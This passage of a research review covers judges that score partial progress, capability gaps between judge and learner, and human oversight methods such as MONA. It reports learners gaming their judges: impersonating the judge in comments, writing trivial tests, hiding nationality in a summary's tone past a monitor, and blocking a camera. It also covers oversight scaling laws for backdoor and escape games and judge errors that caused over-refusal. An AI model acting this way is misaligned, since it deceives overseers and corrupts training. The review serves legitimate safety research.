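| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 66.0 |

The search helped the weaker writer every time but made the stronger one worse on science questions. These figures don't measure the effect of naming the finisher, because Zhang and colleagues used the same wording throughout. The judge also chose among the completed answers, so some of the improvement may have come from that choice rather than from its forecasts.

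Zhang and colleagues tested a different part of the prompt, the standard of evidence. They had judges assess the same answers several times, changing only the instruction that made this standard stricter or more lenient, and measured how often the verdicts changed. The same method would work for testing how verdicts depend on who is assumed to finish the work.

### A test that would decide

To find out whose competence a judge assumes, researchers would need to know how well different players really do from the states it scores. The test could work as follows:

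1. Collect unfinished attempts at a task, and have a weak and a strong policy complete each one many times.
2. Select states that the two policies rank differently, such as A and B in the two-move example. Then confirm the differences with a second batch of rollouts.
3. Ask the judge for the chance of success from each state, using prompts that differ only in the finisher they name: nobody, the weak policy, the strong policy or a perfect player.
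4. Check which policy's success rates the scores follow under each prompt.

The table shows how three imaginary judges would score A and B.

| Judge | A, novice named | B, novice named | A, strong player named | B, strong player named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the prompt | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Always assumes the strong player | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Halves every score for a novice | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

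Only the judge that follows the prompt changes its ranking. The last judge lowers its average score in response to the word "novice", and its score for A is nearly right, but it still scores B higher. A lower average isn't enough, because a search that used these scores would send the novice to the wrong state.

With many states, researchers could fit a separate equation for each prompt $p$:

$$\text{score}_p(s) = a_p + b_p\,V^{\text{weak}}(s) + c_p\,V^{\text{strong}}(s) + \text{error}$$

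A judge that follows the prompt should have a large $b_p$ and a small $c_p$ when the prompt names the weak policy, and the reverse when it names the strong one. A judge that ignores the finisher will have the same coefficients under every prompt. A judge that halves its scores for novices will have a smaller $c_p$ under the novice prompt, but $b_p$ will stay near zero.

The judge may also assume its own level of ability, so it should try to complete the tasks too, and the equation should include its success rate. Questions about the current state, like those in *EmbodiedMonitor*, would show whether it had misread the work so far. Researchers should also try several ways of describing the finisher, because a judge may be unable to tell what "a weak model" can do but might make good use of a success rate or a few examples of its work. To calculate $V^*$ exactly for the perfect player, they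 could use a small puzzle such as the Game of 24, where a program can check every continuation.

The same test would work on people. Researchers would show everyone the same unfinished task and vary only who will finish it, instead of saying that a dog is bad or good. This would separate the assumed finisher from the standard of comparison, which the dog experiment could not do.

Some studies have already run parts of the test. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park and colleagues compared process reward models' scores with the success rates of several language models, but the reward models had no prompt that could name a finisher. QVal compares prompted scores with the values of a single strong policy. Zhang and colleagues name the finisher but never vary it. None of these studies gives a judge the same states under different named finishers and compares its scores with each finisher's success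 rate.

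## Does a capability gap between judge and learner harm training?

A large difference in ability between judge and learner could harm training in two ways. If the judge is far stronger, it may give all of the learner's attempts nearly the same score, so training can't favor the better ones. If the judge is weaker, the learner may produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, and training will then reward them. Most studies of these problems apply only indirectly to partial progress because they score finished answers, which leave no work for anyone to continue.

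### Accurate scores that hardly differ

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy isn't enough, because it ignores how far apart the scores are. They measure the spread with reward variance. If the learner $\pi$ writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\bar r$ is its average score on that prompt, the reward variance is

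$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose a learner has four equally likely answers to a prompt, and two judges score them.

| Judge | Scores, from worst answer to best | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate but flat | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Less accurate | 0.10, 0.60, 0.40, 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 0.085 |

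For complete answers to one prompt, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$\|\nabla J\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

The flat judge's variance is 680 times smaller than the other judge's, so its limit is about 26 times lower.

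Razin and colleagues prove that a small initial gradient can't grow quickly when the variance is low, because low variance makes the higher derivatives small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts for the starting learner. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. This limit applies to improvements in both the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers, however accurate the judge is.

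Two more theorems cover a simplified learner that has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. One shows that training this learner with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. It also shows that training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, if the model gives a high score to a good answer that the learner sometimes writes.

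The other shows that the best reward model depends on the learner. Suppose a theorem has a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A learner that sometimes tries induction but almost never contradiction will learn quickly from the model that rewards induction, but slowly from the other, which gives nearly all of the learner's attempts the same low score. A learner with the opposite habits will learn faster from the model that rewards contradiction.

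To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to write better answers to general requests. They treated a high-quality public reward model's scores as true quality. They trained five other reward models to imitate it, using different mixtures of the learner's own answers and other models' answers. They also made an artificial version of the true reward that kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table shows five of these seven rewards, all converted to the same scale.

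| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the learner's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, all data from the learner | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Imitation, half from the learner | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Imitation, none from the learner | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, an imitation reward improved true quality more than the true reward itself did. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the learner's answers. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them artificial, so the exact figures mean little.

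The imitations' lead was also temporary. With longer training, the learner began to exploit the reward model's errors, so true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. The reward model's accuracy therefore matters more the longer training lasts.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train learners from two model families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true quality differed between learners. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every learner, but it was so inaccurate that gains in its scores did not become gains in quality.

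Variance can also come from an inconsistent judge. *RAR²* (2026) separates the two sources for judges that pass or fail an answer on each criterion of a rubric, or marking guide. If $q$ is the chance that the judge passes a given answer, the variance of its verdicts $v$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)\right]$$

If a judge always passes one half of the answers and always fails the other half, its scores have a variance of 0.25, all of it due to differences between the answers. Tossing a coin for every answer gives the same variance, but all of it is noise.

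The method in *RAR²* has the judge repeat each verdict and drops criteria whose apparent differences are probably noise. On average, it scored 1.6 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter learner and 1.9 points higher with a 30-billion-parameter learner than a method that favours any criterion with apparent differences. But consistent verdicts aren't always right. Removing the randomness from the judge's output made its verdicts more stable but lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15%.

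### Do stronger judges give flatter scores?

These theorems don't involve the judge's ability, and Razin and colleagues got their flattest reward by compressing the scores rather than by using a stronger judge. A mathematician may well distinguish between two poor proofs better than another student could. Scores are flat when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, which depends on the task and the criteria as well as on the judge.

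In an example from *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote a vague health question to ask what a particular medical guideline specified. All four of the learner's sampled answers failed all six criteria, so it could learn nothing from the scores. When the rewriting started from key points in strong models' answers, ten of thirteen criteria separated the learner's attempts. The researchers also kept only questions that the untrained learner passed between 20% and 50% of the time. The trained learner scored 76.5 on a set of hard prompts with this filter and 69.7 without it.

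They then trained the same 32-billion-parameter learner with three different judges, keeping the questions and criteria fixed.

| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (learner before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

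The 32B judge did about as well as the far larger ones, which didn't harm the learner. The 235B judge passed every attempt in a set, or failed every one, slightly less often, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger judges gave flatter scores.

The criteria may explain why a small judge was good enough. The 235B model had written them in advance by comparing stronger models' answers with the learner's, and most of the criteria specified what a good answer must contain. The judge only had to check whether the learner's answer contained it. A judge that must work out for itself whether an answer is right may need more ability.

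Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, also found no harm from a much stronger judge, but little benefit. Their learners, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. After training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the learners chose which new questions to answer about as well as untrained learners that wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained when the answers disagreed. The judge's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

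Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only reinforce answers the learner already gives, and that the learner must answer new questions without the judge's help. Their training was short, using 750 questions, and it penalized the learner for moving far from the original model, so the learner might pick up more from the judge with longer training.

### When the learner outgrows the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a contest between players of different ability. A Houdini tries to get something past a Guard, who tries to stop it. Each has a rating for the contest on the scale used in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

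$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_H$ and $E_G$ are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard. Engels and colleagues fit each rating as a straight line in the player's general ability $g$, with flat stretches where a player is too weak to play or can't improve further. On the sloping part, with intercepts $a$ and slopes $m$, the difference in ratings is

$$E_H - E_G = (a_H - a_G) + m_H\,(g_H - g_G) + (m_H - m_G)\,g_G$$

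The capability gap is $g_H - g_G$. Within one game, it determines the result by itself only if both slopes are the same; otherwise the Guard's own ability matters too. In the debate game, the judge was the Guard. Its rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat ($m_H$ near zero), so the result depends only on the judge's ability. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, the Houdini's slope was steeper, so at a fixed gap the Guard does worse as both sides improve.

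With a 400-point gap, the model predicts that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI. The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. These rates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, each stronger than the last. The language models were prompted to play the games and never trained against the Guard, so the results don't show how quickly a learner would discover a judge's weaknesses.

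Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a learner against a weaker judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They hold that reward hacking, in which a learner earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors, gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the learner. Their learner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The task was competition-style mathematics, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The learner started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

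During training, the judge's scores kept rising while the learner's accuracy peaked and then fell. The learner began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and the learner exploited it faster.

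This result fits the gap account, in which the difference in ability between judge and learner determines how badly training goes wrong. But weakening a judge also makes it less accurate, so the experiment can't show whether the wider gap or the extra errors caused the harm. To separate the two, researchers need to compare judge-learner pairs with similar gaps but different judges.

### Twelve pairs of judges and learners

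*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared twelve pairs of judges and learners. The learners were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school word problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They received each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. In eleven of the pairs, the judge was at least as large as the learner.

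Training made the judges accept more answers without making the answers better. Acceptance on held-out problems rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it, for example from 57% to 91%. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any pair. Under weaker judges it fell, in the worst case from 33% to 2%. The wrong answers the judges accepted were usually fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 and getting 31.

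As a control, Wang rewarded answers for being correct. The larger learner's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller learner showed no detectable gain even in the control, so its flat results may be due to the short training. But short training doesn't explain its steep falls under weak judges, because in the control it ended at 32%, about where it had started.

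Wang measured how much a learner fooled its judge by taking the wrong answers the judge would originally have rejected and calculating the share it later accepted. If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, that share is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

Across the twelve pairs, the final fooled share tended to be lower when the judge was more accurate at the start (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Accuracy here is AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The fooled share's correlation with the capability gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero (−0.80 to 0.34).

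The table shows the two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance to test the gap account.

| Judge and learner | Judge size ÷ learner size | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled share of 0.5 | Final fooled share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B judge, 0.5B learner | 6.3 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 7B judge, 1.5B learner | 4.9 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B judge, 0.5B learner | 3.1 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
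| 3B judge, 1.5B learner | 2.0 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

A bigger gap did not make the judge harder to fool, although it should have, since the judge was larger than the learner in all four pairs. The 0.5B learner fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B learner fooled the 7B judge, and about twice as deeply. The other comparison showed the same pattern. In both comparisons, the judge with the higher AUC took longer to fool.

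Wang still couldn't formally separate the two accounts. The interval for the difference between the correlations with AUC and with the gap runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The two measures also overlap by construction, because Wang defined the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{learner's accuracy})$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With only two learners, the gap is just the judge's AUC on another scale, minus one of two constants. And neither measure had a clear correlation with how soon the learner fooled its judge.

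The results provide even less evidence about judges weaker than the learner. Only one judge was smaller than its learner, and it solved about as many problems as the learner did. The learner fooled it no sooner than it fooled a judge of the learner's own size. Size is also a poor guide to how well a judge resists being fooled. Against the 0.5B learner, three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with fooled shares of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

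A judge's errors can harm a learner that isn't fooling it. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, a 9B judge strict enough to teach abstention rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 8B learner then refused to answer 98% of the questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, although none of them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the learner gave the right capital for about 94% of the questions it had refused.

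The twelve verdicts caused the refusals. With a somewhat more lenient grader, changing only those verdicts by hand from all accepted to all rejected raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The judge and learner were about the same size here, so a large gap between them can't explain the harm.

### Helping a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues tried to protect the weak judge with debate, in which a critic argues against a solution before the judge decides. One model learns to be both solver and critic. The solver earns the share $r$ of the judge's votes that favour the solution, and the critic earns $1-r$.

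With the standard judge, debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. That stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The weakened judge gained more from extra rounds. A critique slowed the decline in its judgement, and a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. With both, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

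The critic can also learn to fool the judge. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. The gains depended on limiting critiques to 150 words, which also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error.

Another approach is to retrain the judge as the learner improves. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and an 8B reward model judges the answers. The Solver trains on the tasks where its answers get the most varied scores, which follows the same logic as reward variance.

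The judge then trains on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them, not by its own scores. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's because only the Solver has trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

With a 4B Solver, a version using a frozen judge kept up for about three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. But the judge may instead have become less reliable as the tasks and answers moved away from its training data. The experiment didn't include a more capable frozen judge, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

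The assumed rankings were also sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, though the rate was above half from the fourth round on. Both kinds of pair were still useful overall, since removing either one lowered the final results.

### Which claims about mismatch hold up

The best-supported claim is that a judge's errors harm training. This happened with learners of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, even when the judge was at least as large as the learner. The Gemini experiments show that weaker judges are riskier, but not whether the capability gap adds to the harm from the judge's errors. The learner in those experiments was the most capable in any of the fooling experiments, and it is well behind today's best models.

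The worry that a judge can be too strong has less support. Flat scores slow learning, both in theory and in experiments with learners of up to about 3 billion parameters. But stronger judges didn't give flatter scores to the 32B learner, and much stronger judges did no visible harm to learners of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Scores for unfinished work can also be flat because the judge assumes a strong finisher. In the two-move example, the variance of the scores across the novice's moves is 0.04 if the judge assumes that the novice will finish, 0.0016 if it assumes the strong player will, and 0 if it assumes a perfect player will. A judge of any ability could give these scores if it had the players' success rates. Developers who use a strong judge for partial work can therefore avoid flat scores by asking it to assume a finisher closer to the learner's level, if it follows the instruction.

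## What the assumption changes for human oversight

When an overseer is less able than the AI system they supervise, every assumption about who will finish the task has a drawback. Suppose the novice from the two-move example oversees the strong player. If the novice scores each position by their own chance of success, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.10, even though the strong player would succeed from B 98% of the time. If the strong player trains on these scores and moves to A, it will succeed 90% of the time. If the novice instead assumes the strong player will finish, B gets the higher score, but the novice has approved a plan that they couldn't carry out and may not understand. They may also be unable to tell whether the plan succeeded or only appeared to.

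### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for overseers in this position. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a harmless-looking step prepares a later one that earns undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early step with the later reward, so it can teach the whole plan even if no overseer would recognise the plan as bad.

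MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The learner optimises one step at a time, and its training rewards foresight only through the overseer's forecasts. In state $s$, it learns to take the action

$$\arg\max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the approval, is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The rewards that actually follow don't count towards the step. Preparing a trick therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer expects the step to be useful.

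If the forecast equals what some policy $\mu$ would go on to earn, the sum in brackets is $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a learner that maximises this sum in every state earns at least as much as $\mu$ on average. A learner more capable than its overseer can do whatever the overseer would have done, so it doesn't fail as Ross and Bagnell's learner did on the narrow road.

### Trivial tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

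Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In two of them, the learner was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and each task had two steps.

In the programming task, the learner writes ten tests and then code to pass them. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the learner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

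In the loan task, the learner summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a learner that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner scored almost perfectly by describing similar finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and a monitor that looked for hints of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA learner scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality hardly affected its score.

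The third environment is a small grid in which the learner should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but a learner that blocks the camera can collect the reward for two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original study's released data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner blocked the camera to collect the extra reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it did so 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

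The two language-model tasks mainly test the effect of ignoring later rewards. Their first-step scores check only that the tests are correct or that the summary leaves out nationality, so they involve little forecasting. The grid task does test a forecast, but an unusually good one, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that solves the task perfectly in the intended way. When they added noise to the forecast, the learner had to plan further ahead to finish reliably, and planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick.

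### Forecasting the AI's play without measuring it

Farquhar and colleagues also discuss who the overseer should assume will finish the task. The most cautious overseers would predict how they would finish it themselves and approve only the steps that would help them do it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too strict, since people can often judge a plan that they couldn't carry out. They expect that overseers should often assume the AI will continue, but judge each step without seeing what the AI does next. Overseers can make this assumption as long as they can see why the step would help.

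Measuring the result instead of forecasting it removes the protection. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The learner soon encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the frozen model. VinePPO's rollouts and a prover's rollouts are also measured results of this kind. They can accurately estimate a policy's chance of success and still be unsuitable for an overseer who doesn't trust the test of success.

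### The cost of MONA and the replies to it

MONA discourages good plans that the overseer can't foresee along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Losing such moves would do only harm in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. In the loan task, however, the developers didn't want the learner to earn the reward that it lost under MONA. The case for MONA therefore depends on how much developers trust the final reward. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

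A MONA learner can still exploit the overseer's errors within a single step, much as learners do in ordinary training. In the programming task, it could write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. A commenter on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's *MONA*, a blog post about the method, objected that training might produce actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that a fairly weak agent would probably end up inefficient but not useless. If the agent is booking a table and the overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. This reply is convincing for mistakes that are easy to notice and undo, but a more capable agent could make mistakes that are hard to notice and hard to undo.

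Overseers also don't have the exact forecasts that the grid experiment used. Heath replaced them with two trained classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best version produced no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and attributes the failures to too little training. A learner that rarely pushes the box into the hole may also be unable to block the camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

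### When a person may have to take over

Sometimes the AI begins the task and a person finishes it. If a person takes over from a state with probability $h$, and otherwise the AI finishes, the value of the state is

$$V(s) = (1-h)\,V^{\text{AI}}(s) + h\,V^{\text{person}}(s)$$

Suppose the strong player is the AI and the novice is the person. A is then worth $0.90 - 0.40h$ and B is worth $0.98 - 0.88h$, so B is better only if $h$ is below one in six. If the person takes over in a quarter of cases, A is worth 0.80 and B is worth 0.76, so the AI should choose A, even though B would be better if the AI always finished alone.

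Chess players meet this problem when they follow an engine's advice into a position that they can't handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied it with teams of two engines, one strong and one weak. The weak partner was Maia 1100, the network that imitates players rated about 1100. The teams played in two formats:

- **Tag team:** a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other.
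- **Hand and brain:** the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The researchers built three engines to suit the weak partner. The engines' opponent was a team made up of the same weak partner and Leela, an open-source version of the chess engine AlphaZero. In the table, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, so an even match gives 50%.

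| Engine | How it allows for its partner | Score in tag team | Score alone against Leela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | Searches ahead using Maia's moves and evaluations | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | Averages over who might play the next two turns | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | Retrains Leela on team games | 55.0% | 12.5% |

In hand and brain, where both sides had a weak partner, the three engines scored between 55% and 60% against Leela, even though all three were much weaker than Leela when playing alone. Being weaker was not enough by itself to win. In tag team, two Maias scored only 7.5%.

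The expector gave up some quality in its own moves to get better ones from its partner. Its own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Some of this gap came from setting traps for the opposing weak player, but there is no opponent when an AI hands a proof or a program to a person. A version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5%. A version that only tried to help its partner scored 57.0%, which is the better guide to such handovers.

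The engines also needed a good model of the partner. The expector built for Maia 1100 scored only 44% when paired with a version of Stockfish weakened to about Maia 1100's strength. When paired with networks that imitate 23 individual players, an expector that relied on the nearest general Maia model had a median score of 53.3%. The model must therefore capture more than the finisher's strength, because two equally weak finishers may need different positions. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human partners to future work.

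### Practising handovers in training

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, applied the tag-team format to written reasoning. A stronger and a weaker model wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems together, and a coin toss decided which model wrote each word. Only the stronger model was trained, using the joint solutions that reached the right answer.

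At first, 99% of the stronger model's solutions used a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker model didn't use. That share fell to 0% within 20 updates. The stronger model's accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the weaker model's 24%. When West and colleagues trained it without a partner, the share of solutions using the notation stayed at 99%, but accuracy still fell, from 40% to 34%. Training with the partner therefore explains the change in notation, but perhaps not the loss of accuracy.

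The stronger model may have just copied its partner's style, since the partner wrote about half the words it trained on. A variant that gave the partner's words less weight also removed the notation, which is some evidence against this explanation. But West and colleagues tested the trained model alone, so the results don't show how much more often the weaker model could finish its work.

### What the successor receives

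Both chess partners can see the whole board, but in many tasks some of the progress exists only in the first worker's memory. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over interrupted tasks. Each successor receives the original request, the unfinished code and some record of the earlier work. A strong successor may reconstruct what happened and succeed without the record, while a weak one may fail even with a good record. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds that how useful partial reasoning is depends partly on how competent the receiving model is.

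A successor's competence can also vary with the kind of work it inherits. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and Li, 2026) tested six receiving models on 1,039 tasks. The models that were best at finding relevant evidence in a code repository were not the best at continuing from earlier conversations, tool use and file work. Structured handover information helped all six models with the first kind of task and most of them with the second.

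Poor notes can weaken a handover. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), six models had to learn the rules of unfamiliar worlds. Late in the process, GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal 57% of the time in a chain of agents that passed on notes, and 74% of the time when the agent kept its memory. With notes from the worlds' designer, every model scored at least 4.61 out of 5, so successors could use the rules once someone had written them down. The agents' own notes fell short because the writers hadn't yet worked out the rules. An evaluator that plans for a handover should therefore score the notes as well as the work.

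There is less evidence about people who step in when AI has difficulty, but it suggests that they rarely finish the work themselves. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task they had done with AI agents. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76.0% moved forward through human help, but the person took over in only 0.7%. Far more often, people added context or clarified the requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). If these recollections are accurate, the AI usually finishes the work after a difficulty, with better information. Developers could check this against logs using, for example, the handback rate in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which measures how often the agent acts again after a person steps in.

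Relying on AI may also change how well people can finish a task alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without the assistant. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules may have left more low-skilled people in the AI group. Participants faced new problems rather than half-finished ones, so the study is only indirect evidence about handovers. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who stayed mentally engaged while using AI did better alone afterwards, though it can't establish that engagement was the cause.

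### A dangerous task that stops at step 6

Partial credit also helps evaluators judge how dangerous a model is, because a model that fails a harmful task may still be able to do most of it. Evaluators can count the milestones it completes, as OSWorld 2.0 does for ordinary computer work. In the experiment with unfamiliar worlds, the four weaker models reached the goal too rarely for completion rates to show much, but their partial marks clearly fell after handovers. Evaluators can also have an expert help the model past a step it fails and see how far it gets.

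Suppose a model has completed five steps of a ten-step task and is stuck on the sixth, which it completes 5% of the time. It completes each of the last four steps 80% of the time. An expert completes any step 95% of the time.

| Who continues from step 6 | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone | $0.05 \times 0.8^4$ | 0.02 |
| The model, once an expert has completed step 6 | $0.8^4$ | 0.41 |
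| The expert alone | $0.95^5$ | 0.77 |

A checklist with equal weights scores the model at 50%, which matches none of these chances. To estimate reliability, the evaluator should assume that the model finishes the task alone. A company that leaves the model unattended at step 6 should expect success 2% of the time, however useful the work would be to an expert.

The 2% figure could greatly understate the risk. Someone who wants to misuse the model can hire an expert, use a second model or keep trying, and better tools may later get the model past step 6. A missed danger may also do more harm than a false alarm, which is another reason to assume a stronger finisher.

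The help can be quite small. If the model makes 20 independent attempts at step 6 and an expert picks a good one whenever there is one, the chance of getting past the step rises from 0.05 to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. Choosing one of 20 options conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information. An evaluator can report the number of bits as a measure of how much help the model needed.

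Assisted success is also easier to observe. By the formula from Park and colleagues, an evaluator would need 145 attempts from step 6 to have a 95% chance of seeing the model finish alone at least once, but only six attempts if an expert has completed that step.

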